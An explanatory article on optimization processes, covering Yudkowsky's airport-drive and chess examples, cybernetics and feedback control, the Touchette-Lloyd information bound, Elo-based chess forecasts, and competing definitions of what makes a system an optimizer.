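# Optimization processes: predicting outcomes without predicting the steps

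## Predicting where a process ends without predicting its steps

An optimization process is one whose outcome is easier to predict from a target than from its mechanics, because it reaches states that would otherwise be improbable. Examples include a strong chess player and natural selection, which keeps producing organisms that survive and breed well although nobody can predict the exact form of the next one. The term in this sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who developed it in a series of blog posts in 2008. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers had already described how people can predict the end of a process without predicting nearly any of the steps.

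### A drive and a chess game

The two standard examples come from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). In one, a local friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, and he need not even know which part of the city they start from. He is still so confident of reaching the airport that he gets into the car with little time to spare before his flight.

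The visitor's forecast depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the plane, and on assuming that the friend can plan a drive across town and knows this city well enough to do it. This last assumption is about the friend and the city together, and it is very abstract, since the visitor can make it without knowing a single street or which streets his friend knows. The forecast would be a bad one if the friend secretly hoped to keep him for the weekend or had moved to the city the day before.

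In the chess example, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess the next move, he can only look for the best one he can find himself, so he would guess the same move for either man. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict any single move, but it does help him predict which of three classes the final position will fall into: a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr. G, or a draw. Someone who thought the players equal might give each a 25 per cent chance of winning and leave 50 per cent for a draw, while someone convinced that Kasparov is better might give him 70 per cent and Mr. G 5. Each class includes a vast number of final positions, but the forecast is still informative because a vast number of other positions would count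 against it.

Here too the forecaster relies on a target (the rules of chess define a won position), on competence, and on a fit between competence and surroundings. The fit is narrow, since Kasparov's strength supports a forecast about this board and this opponent but not about who would win at poker. Because Mr. G is working against Kasparov, the forecaster can only assign probabilities to the outcomes, whereas the visitor in the car could be almost certain.

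### Two ordinary ways to predict

People usually predict what something will do by starting from its present state and working forward. To predict where the planets will be in a thousand years, an astronomer starts with a model of all the major bodies and advances it step by step. Similarly, Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (2008) points out that one cannot normally predict where billiard balls will end up after a shot without following the collisions in between. This method needs an accurate starting state, and it yields every intermediate state along with the final one.

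Simple problems sometimes have a closed formula, which gives the result without working through the steps. For example, if a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it shows heads after any even number of minutes and tails after any odd number, so it shows heads after 100 minutes. The formula also gives the state at any step along the way, such as tails after 37 minutes.

The visitor's method in the car differs from both of these. The visitor can predict the destination without knowing the starting point, but can't predict the turn at any intersection along the way. This requires knowing the driver's wishes and abilities, which are facts about the world at the start of the trip, so the forecast doesn't depend on the future influencing the past. The forecast also covers much less than a simulation would. The visitor can say that the car will reach the airport, but not in which lane,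 at what minute or with how much petrol left.

### Small targets in large spaces

Five terms make it possible to say what such a forecast consists of. All five apply to the drive.

| Term | Meaning | In the drive to the airport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search space | All the outcomes, designs or plans among which the process could have ended | Every spot where the car could be an hour later |
| Path | The sequence of intermediate steps between the start and the outcome | The turns, one intersection after another |
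| Target | The set of outcomes the process tends to bring about, small compared with all the outcomes possible | The stretch of kerb outside the departure hall |
| Preference ordering | A ranking of outcomes that an observer attributes to the process, whether or not the process represents it internally | At the airport in time, then at the airport late, then anywhere else |
| Baseline | The probabilities the outcomes would have if the process were absent or acted at random | The chance of ending at that kerb if a die decided every turn |

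The baseline is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the route passes twenty intersections with three choices at each, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of turns. Even if 10,000 of them ended at the airport, a driver who chose at random would get there about once in 350,000 trips. Yet the visitor puts almost all his probability on the airport, and his knowledge of the driver has to account for the whole difference. If the town's only road led to the airport, he could make the same forecast about a driver with no plan, and its success would not be evidence of optimization.

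Yudkowsky usually illustrates a small target with a car. In his essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he says that jumbling all its parts, or all its atoms, at random would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, not even a cart. His 2008 post *Optimization* uses a Toyota Corolla of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Someone who tried one random arrangement in every Planck interval, an extremely short unit of time, would wait many times the age of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. Even if someone rearranged only the parts of the air conditioner, in thousands of different ways, nearly every attempt would leave a recognisable car that no longer cools its passengers. Someone who wants to travel in comfort would rank all these cars below the original.

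Vastly more possible designs are worse than the Corolla than are as good or better. Some are better, including cars that are faster, safer and use less fuel, so the Corolla is optimized but not optimal. In general, a process can be an optimizer without finding the best possible outcome. The Corolla is also improbable only relative to a random draw from the possible designs, and it becomes quite likely when engineers are involved.

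Planning has the same structure as design, with possible futures in place of possible machines. Few of the legal move sequences open to a chess player lead to a win against a good opponent, much as few arrangements of car parts can be driven. The comparison fits many real optimizers only loosely. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats the label "optimizer" as an approximation for both evolution and human beings, since neither has fully consistent preferences.

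### Older versions of the idea

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing remarkable in the drive and told Yudkowsky to learn control theory. The commenter wrote that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

The complaint is historically fair. William James drew the contrast in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes at length. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it reaches the magnet, while Romeo can take any number of paths to the same end.

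During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to extrapolate where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay that became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The essay calls behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because it runs in an orderly way without any state at which its running is supposed to end.

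Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal governs what the system does next. In one of their examples, a person who wants to drink decides to bring the glass to his mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to move. In patients with a damaged cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes near, and the water spills. These patients have the same aim as anyone else, but the correction has failed. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, which left open how to tell a real target from one that an observer has read into the behaviour.

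In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby recommended asking first what a machine could possibly do, and only then why it does one thing in particular. The set of things it could do is the search space. Ashby also described a game small enough to check by hand. Player D picks a row of the table below, then player R sees the choice and picks a column. R wins if the letter where the row and column cross is *a*.

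| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D plays 1 | b | a | c |
| D plays 2 | a | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. An onlooker who knows that R wants an *a* and that R can read the table can therefore predict the outcome before D moves. He can't predict R's column, because it depends on what D does. He must be right about the target, since R could force a *b* or a *c* just as easily. In Ashby's second table, which contains no *c*, an R who wants a *c* always loses, however well he plays. These examples show what target, competence and fit each contribute to the prediction, and they are the same three things the visitor had to know about his driver.

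In the game, R knows the right answer to every move. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, described the homeostat, a machine that has to find its answers by trial. It has four boxes of electrical components that disturb one another, each with a needle. A bystander can set the connections in any way. If the needles do not then settle at the centre, the machine keeps changing its internal conditions until they do, using some 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers. The designer had not foreseen in detail which combinations would work, so even he could predict only where the needles would settle, not how they would get there.

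Philosophers came to the subject by asking what it means to have a belief. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer: tracing the physics of its circuits, following its program, or assuming that it has certain goals and information and will do whatever is most rational given them. He called the last the intentional stance. He first presented it as a way to guess the machine's next move, but ten years later he put more weight on coarser forecasts. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagined a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to buy wine on the way home because his boss is coming to dinner. Both predict that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Earthling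 can predict this from the phone call alone, whereas the Martian has to compute every intersection along the way, down to the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house.

Yudkowsky's 2008 addition to these ideas was mostly a broader scope and a way to measure optimization. He wanted a word broader than "intelligence" that would cover natural selection, and he expressed an optimizer's strength in bits, relative to a baseline. His later wording is closer to Dennett's. The entry *Optimization* on the discussion site LessWrong, which he edited in May 2026, now describes optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process" when we can easily predict the outcome by supposing that something has steered it to a target. On that account, the chess program Stockfish counts as an optimizer because a forecaster can predict more by assuming it is heading for a won position than by working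 through its code.

The same entry also describes an optimization process as moving the world into otherwise improbable states, which is true of the process whether or not an observer takes the intentional stance toward it. Dennett's Martian could do without the stance entirely, and the bottle of wine would still arrive. Dennett's sensible answer was that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it predicts is a matter of objective fact.

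### The order of the task

The 2008 post *Optimization* describes the core of a procedure in which an observer uses part of the evidence to infer what a system prefers, uses those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then uses both to predict future outcomes. In practice there is one more step before these and one after, and someone checking another person's forecast can follow the same order.

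1. Decide whether there is an optimizer at all. A pinball also ends up in a predictable hole, and readers of *Belief in Intelligence* argued at length over whether gravity should count.
2. Work out the target, which may differ from the one that the system's makers or admirers have in mind.
3. Estimate how strongly the system optimizes, against a stated baseline and in the surroundings where it will have to act.
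4. Derive the forecast, and say which features of the outcome it covers.
5. Look for the conditions under which it would fail, such as a mistaken target, an obstacle too great for the system, or an opponent who steers better.

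## Why an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path

The commenter who told Yudkowsky to learn control theory also wrote, under *Belief in Intelligence*, that we can know the consequence without knowing the actions because "the actions were chosen to produce the result". His thermostat runs the heating for as long as it takes to bring the room back to 20°C, however the weather or guests have changed the temperature. Because the heating responds to these disturbances, it is hard to predict when it will run but easy to predict the room's temperature.

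Unlike the thermostat, a clockwork timer that runs the heating from six to eight every morning makes it easy to predict when the heating will be on, but not how warm the room will be, because that depends on the weather. Control engineers call the timer open-loop control, because nothing about the room affects what the heating does. They call the thermostat closed-loop control, or feedback.

The arithmetic behind feedback is short. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), analysed a proportional controller, which pushes a system back by an amount that depends on its estimated distance from the target. In the case of a room, let X be the deviation from 20°C and Z the error of the thermometer. The controller reads X + Z and applies a correction of that size, so the deviation afterwards is

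X′ = X − (X + Z) = −Z.

The original deviation X cancels out, so only the thermometer's error Z remains, whether the room started two degrees too cold or fifteen too warm. The correction is X + Z, so it varies about as much as X does, and someone who doesn't know X can't predict it. An ordinary thermostat can only switch the heating on or off and needs several rounds, but each round acts to reduce whatever deviation is left.

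This assumes that the heater is strong enough. In a very cold winter, it might run all day without reaching 20°C. We could then predict exactly what the heater would do, but the temperature would depend on the weather.

The explanation does not require foresight. In Ashby's homeostat, the position of the needles determined which random connections were kept. Natural selection also works by keeping variants rather than choosing actions. In both cases, what happens next depends on how the last attempt turned out.

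Another reader replied that the commenter was making Yudkowsky's own point. The commenter and Yudkowsky differed mainly over whether the situation is remarkable. The commenter said that we know exactly how a thermostat chooses its actions, nearly know how a driver does, and know almost nothing about how Kasparov does. He attributed this to ignorance rather than mystery. He was right that all three work by feedback, but feedback explains much less about Kasparov than about the thermostat. A thermostat needs only a thermometer and a heater that warms the room. No instrument shows how far a chess position is from a win, and estimating that is a large part of a player's skill, so confidence that Kasparov will win has to come from his record.

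### A walker on a grid

Suppose a walker will take one of the shortest routes from the bottom-left cell of a 10 by 10 grid to the top-right cell, and an onlooker knows only this. The walker needs nine steps right and nine steps up, in any order, which gives 18!/(9! × 9!) = 48,620 routes. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the routes are equally likely, their entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so the onlooker has about 15.6 bits of uncertainty about the route and 0 bits about the endpoint.

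Some of this gap would exist without any target. Anyone who knows a whole path also knows where it ends, so the endpoint can never be more uncertain than the path. Suppose a man starts from the same cell of a larger grid and takes 18 steps, tossing a coin before each one to choose between right and up. His path has 18 bits of uncertainty, but he can end on only 19 cells, and the uncertainty about which one is about 3.1 bits. He reaches the walker's destination 18.5 per cent of the time.

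No single step distinguishes the walker from the man with the coin. If someone asks the onlooker before the start about the seventh step, he should give right and up 50 per cent each, whichever of the two is moving. If he knows the walker's target, he knows that the path must contain nine steps right and nine steps up, but not their order. That reduces his uncertainty about the path only from 18 bits to 15.6, yet it raises the probability of the top-right cell from 18.5 to 100 per cent.

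So far the walker could have been following a fixed list of steps. If somebody shoves her one cell to the left halfway there and she keeps following the list, she will end up one cell short of the corner. If she instead checks where she is and continues from there, she will take one more step to the right and arrive. Every possible shove then adds possible paths, but the uncertainty about the endpoint stays at 0. She doesn't need a plan, because she could step in random directions, take back every step that leads away from the corner, and still get there, though it would take longer.

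### Starting from an unknown cell

Now suppose the grid wraps around, so that a step off the right-hand edge leads to the left-hand edge of the same row, and a step off the top leads to the bottom. The walker is blindfolded and starts on one of the 100 cells at random, so the uncertainty about her position is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Any fixed instruction, such as three steps right and five up, shifts all 100 possible positions together, so she could still end on any of the 100 cells.

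To reach one chosen cell every time, she has to find out where she started, which takes 6.64 bits of information. If somebody tells her only her starting column, which is 3.32 bits, she can walk to the chosen cell's column, but her row remains as uncertain as before.

If the grid has walls instead, the blindfolded walker can get to the top-right corner from any starting cell by trying nine steps right and nine up, staying where she is whenever she bumps into a wall. Her uncertainty about her position falls from 6.64 bits to 0, although she has learnt nothing about where she started. The walls limit where she can end up, as the sides of a valley do for a ball rolling to the bottom. From the corner, she can then reach any other cell by counting her steps, say four left and five down.

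On the walled grid, a forecaster can therefore predict that she will reach the corner if he knows which way she will push. On the grid that wraps round, he also has to know that she can see or that somebody is guiding her.

### The Touchette-Lloyd inequality

A theorem published in 2000 covers both grids. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can buy at most one bit of extra entropy reduction, beyond what is possible without such information. In symbols,

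ΔH ≤ B + I(X; C).

- X is the state of the system before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the action. On the grid, X and X′ are the walker's first and last cells.
- ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the entropy reduction. The entropy H(X) is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which becomes log₂ 100 for 100 equally likely cells.
- B is the best blind reduction, meaning the most that any policy can achieve, from any starting distribution, if its actions don't depend on the state.
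- I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between state and action. It measures how much someone who saw only the action would learn about the state.

| Case | Entropy before | Entropy after | Best blind reduction (B) | Information required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wraps round, walker reaches the chosen cell | 6.64 | 0 | 0 | at least 6.64 |
| Wraps round, walker reaches the chosen column | 6.64 | 3.32 | 0 | at least 3.32 |
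| Walls, walker reaches the corner | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 | at least 0 |

With walls, the inequality can't be used to tell a walker with perfect eyesight from a blindfolded one. Both end in the corner, and the blindfolded walker gets there without any information.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's later paper groups the cases by the action taken. One group, for example, is all the walkers who go three cells left and two down. Everyone in the group takes the same action, so it works as a blind policy would and can't reduce the group's entropy by more than B. Averaged over all the groups, the remaining entropy is at least H(X|C) − B. Someone who doesn't know a walker's group is at least that uncertain about where she ends, so H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the inequality.

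Each group may have started from a much narrower range of cells than the walkers as a whole, which is why B has to be a maximum over all starting distributions. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, illustrates this with a system whose state is a string of five binary digits. If the controller enters the same string, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, it jumps at random to one of the other 31 strings. Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two strings, so the entropy is 1 bit. A blind guess is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. A controller that reads one bit to tell the two strings apart always enters the right one and reduces the entropy to 0. With that one bit of information, it ends 1 bit below the starting entropy and about 3.5 bits below the result of the blind guess. The inequality still holds because B is 0, which a blind policy achieves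 when only one starting string is possible.

In some cases the bound is exact. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly doesn't change those odds. With a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the controller can ensure the switch ends up off in 90 per cent of cases. The sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the switch's entropy falls by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.47.

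The bound can also be far too low. *Proof Explained* gives another example, in which a wrong guess leaves the five-digit string unchanged. A controller reads the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. From a uniform start, the controller reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, and the best blind reduction is 1 bit, so an observer could conclude only that the controller uses at least 1.17 bits of information, although it uses four. If the observer tests it only on strings that end in 1, the reduction rises to 4 bits and the bound to 3. Observers who want to know how much a system perceives should therefore test it from several starting distributions.

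Some systems become more uncertain whatever a controller does, so the controller needs information just to hold them in place. Touchette and Lloyd simulated one of these, the logistic map, in which each value x is followed by rx(1 − x). At r = 3.7825 the map is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting values soon grow large. Their controller adjusted r slightly whenever x came near 0.736, a value that the map leaves unchanged. They switched the controller on at step 50, and x stayed close to this value until they switched it off at step 150, when the instability returned at once. Someone who knew about the controller could have predicted x at step 100 without knowing its starting value, but not at step 200.

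This form of the inequality covers only a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes an analogous result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control. The inequality also does not measure whether an outcome is wanted, so a walker who reaches the same wrong cell every time achieves the full reduction. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions, which can be used to grade outcomes.

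### Information without a world model

The inequality doesn't show that a system must contain a model of the world to reach its target reliably against disturbances. If the blindfolded walker follows a friend's directions, "three left, two down", her actions carry all 6.64 bits about her starting cell, but she may have no idea what the grid looks like. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Without models* said that a thermostat has a model only in the degenerate sense in which a line is a conic section. Its temperature reading leads directly to its next action, without memory or prediction.

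To reach a target, a walker needs a rule that suits the grid as well as knowledge of her position. Suppose the columns and rows of the wrap-round grid are numbered from 0 to 9, and she takes twice as many steps right as her starting column number and twice as many up as her starting row number. Her starting cell can be worked out from her steps, but each of the 100 starting cells leads to a different final cell, so her endpoint is as uncertain as her starting cell.

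Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They too measured success by how little the outcome varies. They argued that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state. Its response is therefore a function of the state, which is a weaker sense of "model" than the title suggests. A lookup table that lists one response for each state would qualify.

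### The result and the moves in chess

Elo ratings make it possible to put numbers on the chess example. If a player is rated D points above the opponent, the formula for the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 400-point gap gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point gap gives 0.99. A draw counts as half a point, so these aren't probabilities of winning. A score of 91 from 100 games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Whatever the share of draws, the uncertainty about whether a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss is less than 0.75 bits at a 400-point gap and at most about 0.14 bits at an 800-point gap.

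The moves are much more uncertain than the outcome. If the stronger player makes 40 moves and a spectator can narrow each one down to four equally plausible options, each move has 2 bits of uncertainty and all 40 together have 80 bits. That corresponds to about 10²⁴ possible sequences, not counting the opponent's replies.

People can sometimes predict the result of a series of chess games without predicting the moves. Kasparov once won all 32 of his games against a set of chess computers, and he recalled that this "didn't come as much of a surprise". If there were no draws, a player with a 400-point rating advantage would win all 32 games only about 5 per cent of the time, but a player with an 800-point advantage would do so about 73 per cent of the time. People who expected a perfect score must have thought the gap very large, but they could hardly have predicted how each game would go.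 In one game, Kasparov was drifting into trouble and escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused.

By 1997 this confidence was no longer justified. *Chess and Informatics* records that IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, a score the Elo formula would predict for a rating gap of just under 60 points. When two players are that close, knowing what both of them want does little to help predict who will win.

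### Why a better player's moves stay unpredictable

A spectator who plays chess less well than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, explains why. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. By building a machine that played better than they did, the programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee all its moves unaided.

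The principle applies only where people cannot play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, people can learn a perfect strategy, so no opponent can surprise them with a better one. Even where the principle applies, a spectator can predict some of a grandmaster's moves, such as an obvious recapture.

A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, though it would take an absurd amount of time, and the person could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The entry already limits its claim to predictions made without machine aid. In practice, the principle concerns what a forecaster can work out in the time available.

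People can predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game without predicting its moves. A player who could predict each move would know what to play, but he can predict a win from the machine's record without being able to play like it. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way people become surer that a chess program will win, but less sure what it will do next, as their confidence in it grows.

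A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* noticed that probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict the result, because one also has to know that he is trying to win. Suppose a four-sided die chose each move from four that a spectator considers plausible. The spectator would forecast the die's next move just as he would forecast Kasparov's, but he would expect the die to lose to a grandmaster. If Kasparov made a strange move, the spectator would suspect that he had missed something Kasparov saw, whereas he would think the same move from the die was probably a blunder.

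A spectator with unlimited time could calculate what his probabilities for the moves in each position imply about the whole game. They would describe the die's play rather than Kasparov's, so he would have to revise them. Real spectators can't do this calculation, so they combine a rough guess about each move with a separate, better-founded judgement about the result.

Knowing the target still helps an observer predict the moves. In a 2016 piece for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Yudkowsky compared a strong chess program to a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will lead to a win. A person without computer help would predict the same next move for both, by asking which move is most likely to win. Early in the game, this leaves many candidates. If only one move leads to checkmate and the spectator can see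 it, he can predict the move as well as the result, just as the onlooker at the grid can predict every remaining step once the walker has taken her nine steps to the right.

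## Deciding whether a system is an optimizer

Someone who meets an unfamiliar system first has to decide whether it is heading toward a particular outcome. They can check whether naming a target shortens the description of what the system does, whether a simpler mechanical account would do as well, whether the system still reaches that outcome after a disturbance, and whether a small change would send it somewhere else.

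### Whether a target shortens the description

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes its test from minimum message length, a method that prefers whichever hypothesis gives the shortest complete description of the data. Suppose an observer has to send someone a record of what a system did. Stating the system's goal and how powerful it is adds to the message, so the statement is worth including only if it shortens the rest by more than its own length.

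Suppose an observer watches a walker make 20 trips from different starting cells on a 100-cell grid that wraps around. Listing the 20 final cells takes 6.64 bits each, or 133 bits in all. If 18 trips end on the same cell, the observer can instead name that cell as the target (6.64 bits) and give the walker's success rate as 90 per cent, chosen from 16 possible levels (4 bits). Each success then takes only 0.15 bits to report, while each failure takes 9.95 bits because the observer has to report both the miss and the final cell. The whole message takes 33 bits, about 100 fewer than the list.

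After a single successful trip, the same method would lengthen the message from 6.64 bits to 10.8. Yudkowsky also counts the bits needed to state the initial assumption that there is an optimizer with unknown preferences. If that takes another 20 bits, the walker has to reach the cell five times in a row before the message gets shorter. Yudkowsky calls the net saving in bits an "epistemic profit".

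A commenter on *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a 2012 thread that revisited Yudkowsky's post, used a fair coin to argue that the idea leads to absurdity. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that many tosses will give close to 50 per cent heads. But about 96 per cent of all possible sequences of 100 tosses contain between 40 and 60 heads, so predicting that range provides only about 0.05 of the 100 bits needed to specify the sequence. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave much the same answer to people who thought that nature optimizes for entropy. High-entropy states make up nearly all the possible outcomes, so predicting that a system will end up in one conveys almost no information.

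### Whether a simpler mechanical account exists

A coin that always lands heads easily passes the compression test. But "the coin always comes up heads" is shorter than "the coin wants to land heads" and predicts just as much. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description without optimization. He expects explaining a system by its target to work better than explaining it mechanically when people can disturb the system enough to make its steps unpredictable, but its narrow outcome stays predictable.

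A pinball seems to meet this condition. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, even someone who knew the ball's starting position to the precision of an atom could predict its motion for fewer than 12 bounces. Yet everyone knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* suggested imagining the machine as branching tubes, where the ball may fall left or right at each junction. Someone who knows the probabilities of each turn can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without assuming that it is trying to. Another reader noted that gravity doesn't let water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, and that a fault in the machine can trap the ball for good.

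The entry *Optimization* makes the same point with a ball on a complicated mountain. To predict how far the ball will roll, a forecaster should follow the steepest slope down from each point until the ball gets stuck in a pit. The forecaster would go wrong by assuming that the ball steers around pits to reach the bottom quickly, though assuming a target does work better for predicting Stockfish.

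Dennett set a similar condition for the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, he counted as a believer any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by someone who treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He considered the theory that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could predict that without it.

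*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of Dennett's other examples. Someone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler account. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

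Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on who is judging it. *Measuring Optimization Power* calls the criterion epistemic rather than physical, since a sufficiently powerful mind, like Dennett's Martian, could predict a person's actions mechanically, without considering their goals. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in 2018 because he wanted to be able to tell from a program's code whether it was an optimizer before anyone ran it. If the label applies only to systems that the observer can't predict mechanically, it stops applying to a program once he has the code and enough computing power.

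### Whether the system still arrives after a disturbance

In a 2020 LessWrong post, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite perturbations. This definition does not depend on what the observer can calculate. Flint considers whether the system would have reached its target from other starting states, rather than how improbable the final state is, as Yudkowsky does.

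Flint's smallest example is a program that finds √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves x downhill by an amount proportional to the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If each step is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching 1.414. If somebody overwrites 1.393 with 2 while the program is running, the next value is 1.2, and the program approaches √2 again. Most software would crash, give a wrong answer or be unaffected by such interference.

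Flint assumed the basin includes every number the computer can store, but with this step size the basin is smaller. From 3, the program jumps to −1.2 and settles at −√2, which minimizes the function equally well. From 0, it stays put, and from 10 it jumps to −186 and then moves ever further from 0. An observer who tried only 1 and 2 would miss all of this, so the test has to include disturbances as large as any the forecast is meant to cover.

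Flint also imagined a sealed chamber containing builders, materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day and still finish a house that matches the blueprint. If someone nudges one of several moving billiard balls, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that receives a push stays in its new orbit. Neither the balls nor the satellite recover from the disturbance, so they don't count as optimizing systems, even though an astronomer can predict the satellite's path very well.

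A system that fails once may still be an optimizer. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of the best poker player at a table, who can lose through bad luck even though he would probably have won with different cards. An observer needs to see many deals, or to know what the player would have done with other hands.

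A more demanding test is to change what the system's actions do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), following Kenton and colleagues (2023), defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will make a cold room colder. A driver who learns that his steering is reversed will turn the wheel the other way and still reach the airport. The thermostat can keep the room at its set temperature when the weather changes, but not when its own effects are reversed, so a forecast of the room's temperature depends on the wiring staying the same.

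### Whether a small change gives it another target

A ball in a smooth valley rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so it is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. A barrier halfway down would stop it, but a sufficiently capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The ball and robot together therefore withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. They are also more fragile in one respect, because cutting a wire or altering a single bit of memory might disable the robot, whereas few tiny changes would stop a ball from rolling.

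Some tiny changes would leave the robot working but redirect it. If a programmer reverses a sign in its code, it may carry the ball to the highest point of the valley just as reliably as it used to carry it to the lowest. No comparable change would make the ball roll uphill by itself. Flint used such differences to describe optimizing systems in three ways:

- **Robustness** is the range of disturbances, in kind and in size, after which the system still reaches its target.
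- **Duality** is how clearly an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. A tree grows back after someone cuts off a branch, but no one part of it does the growing while the rest undergoes it.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as reliable. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once.

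If a system is retargetable, a forecaster can update its target without revising everything else he knows about it. When someone turns a thermostat up from 20°C to 22°C, he only has to change the temperature in his forecast. Interfering with the sensor can also redirect the system. For example, warming the thermometer with a lamp leaves the room colder than the dial setting. A tree is hard to retarget but is still an optimizing system, so a lack of retargetability does not rule a system out.

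### Where the two definitions part

The ball rolling down a smooth valley is the simplest case on which Yudkowsky and Flint disagree. Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizer, while Yudkowsky's second condition excludes it because gravity explains its motion. Both would still make the same forecast for an undisturbed ball. The classification matters once there is a barrier, because an observer who thinks the ball has a goal may expect it to find a way around.

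The pinball also counts as an optimizer under Flint's definition, since it reaches the hole from almost anywhere on the table. The ball on the rugged mountain counts if the target includes every pit where it might get stuck, but then knowing the target doesn't help predict which pit it will end up in. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, accepts that such systems are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind. Alex Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) likewise uses "optimization" for the broader category, including balls that roll into basins.

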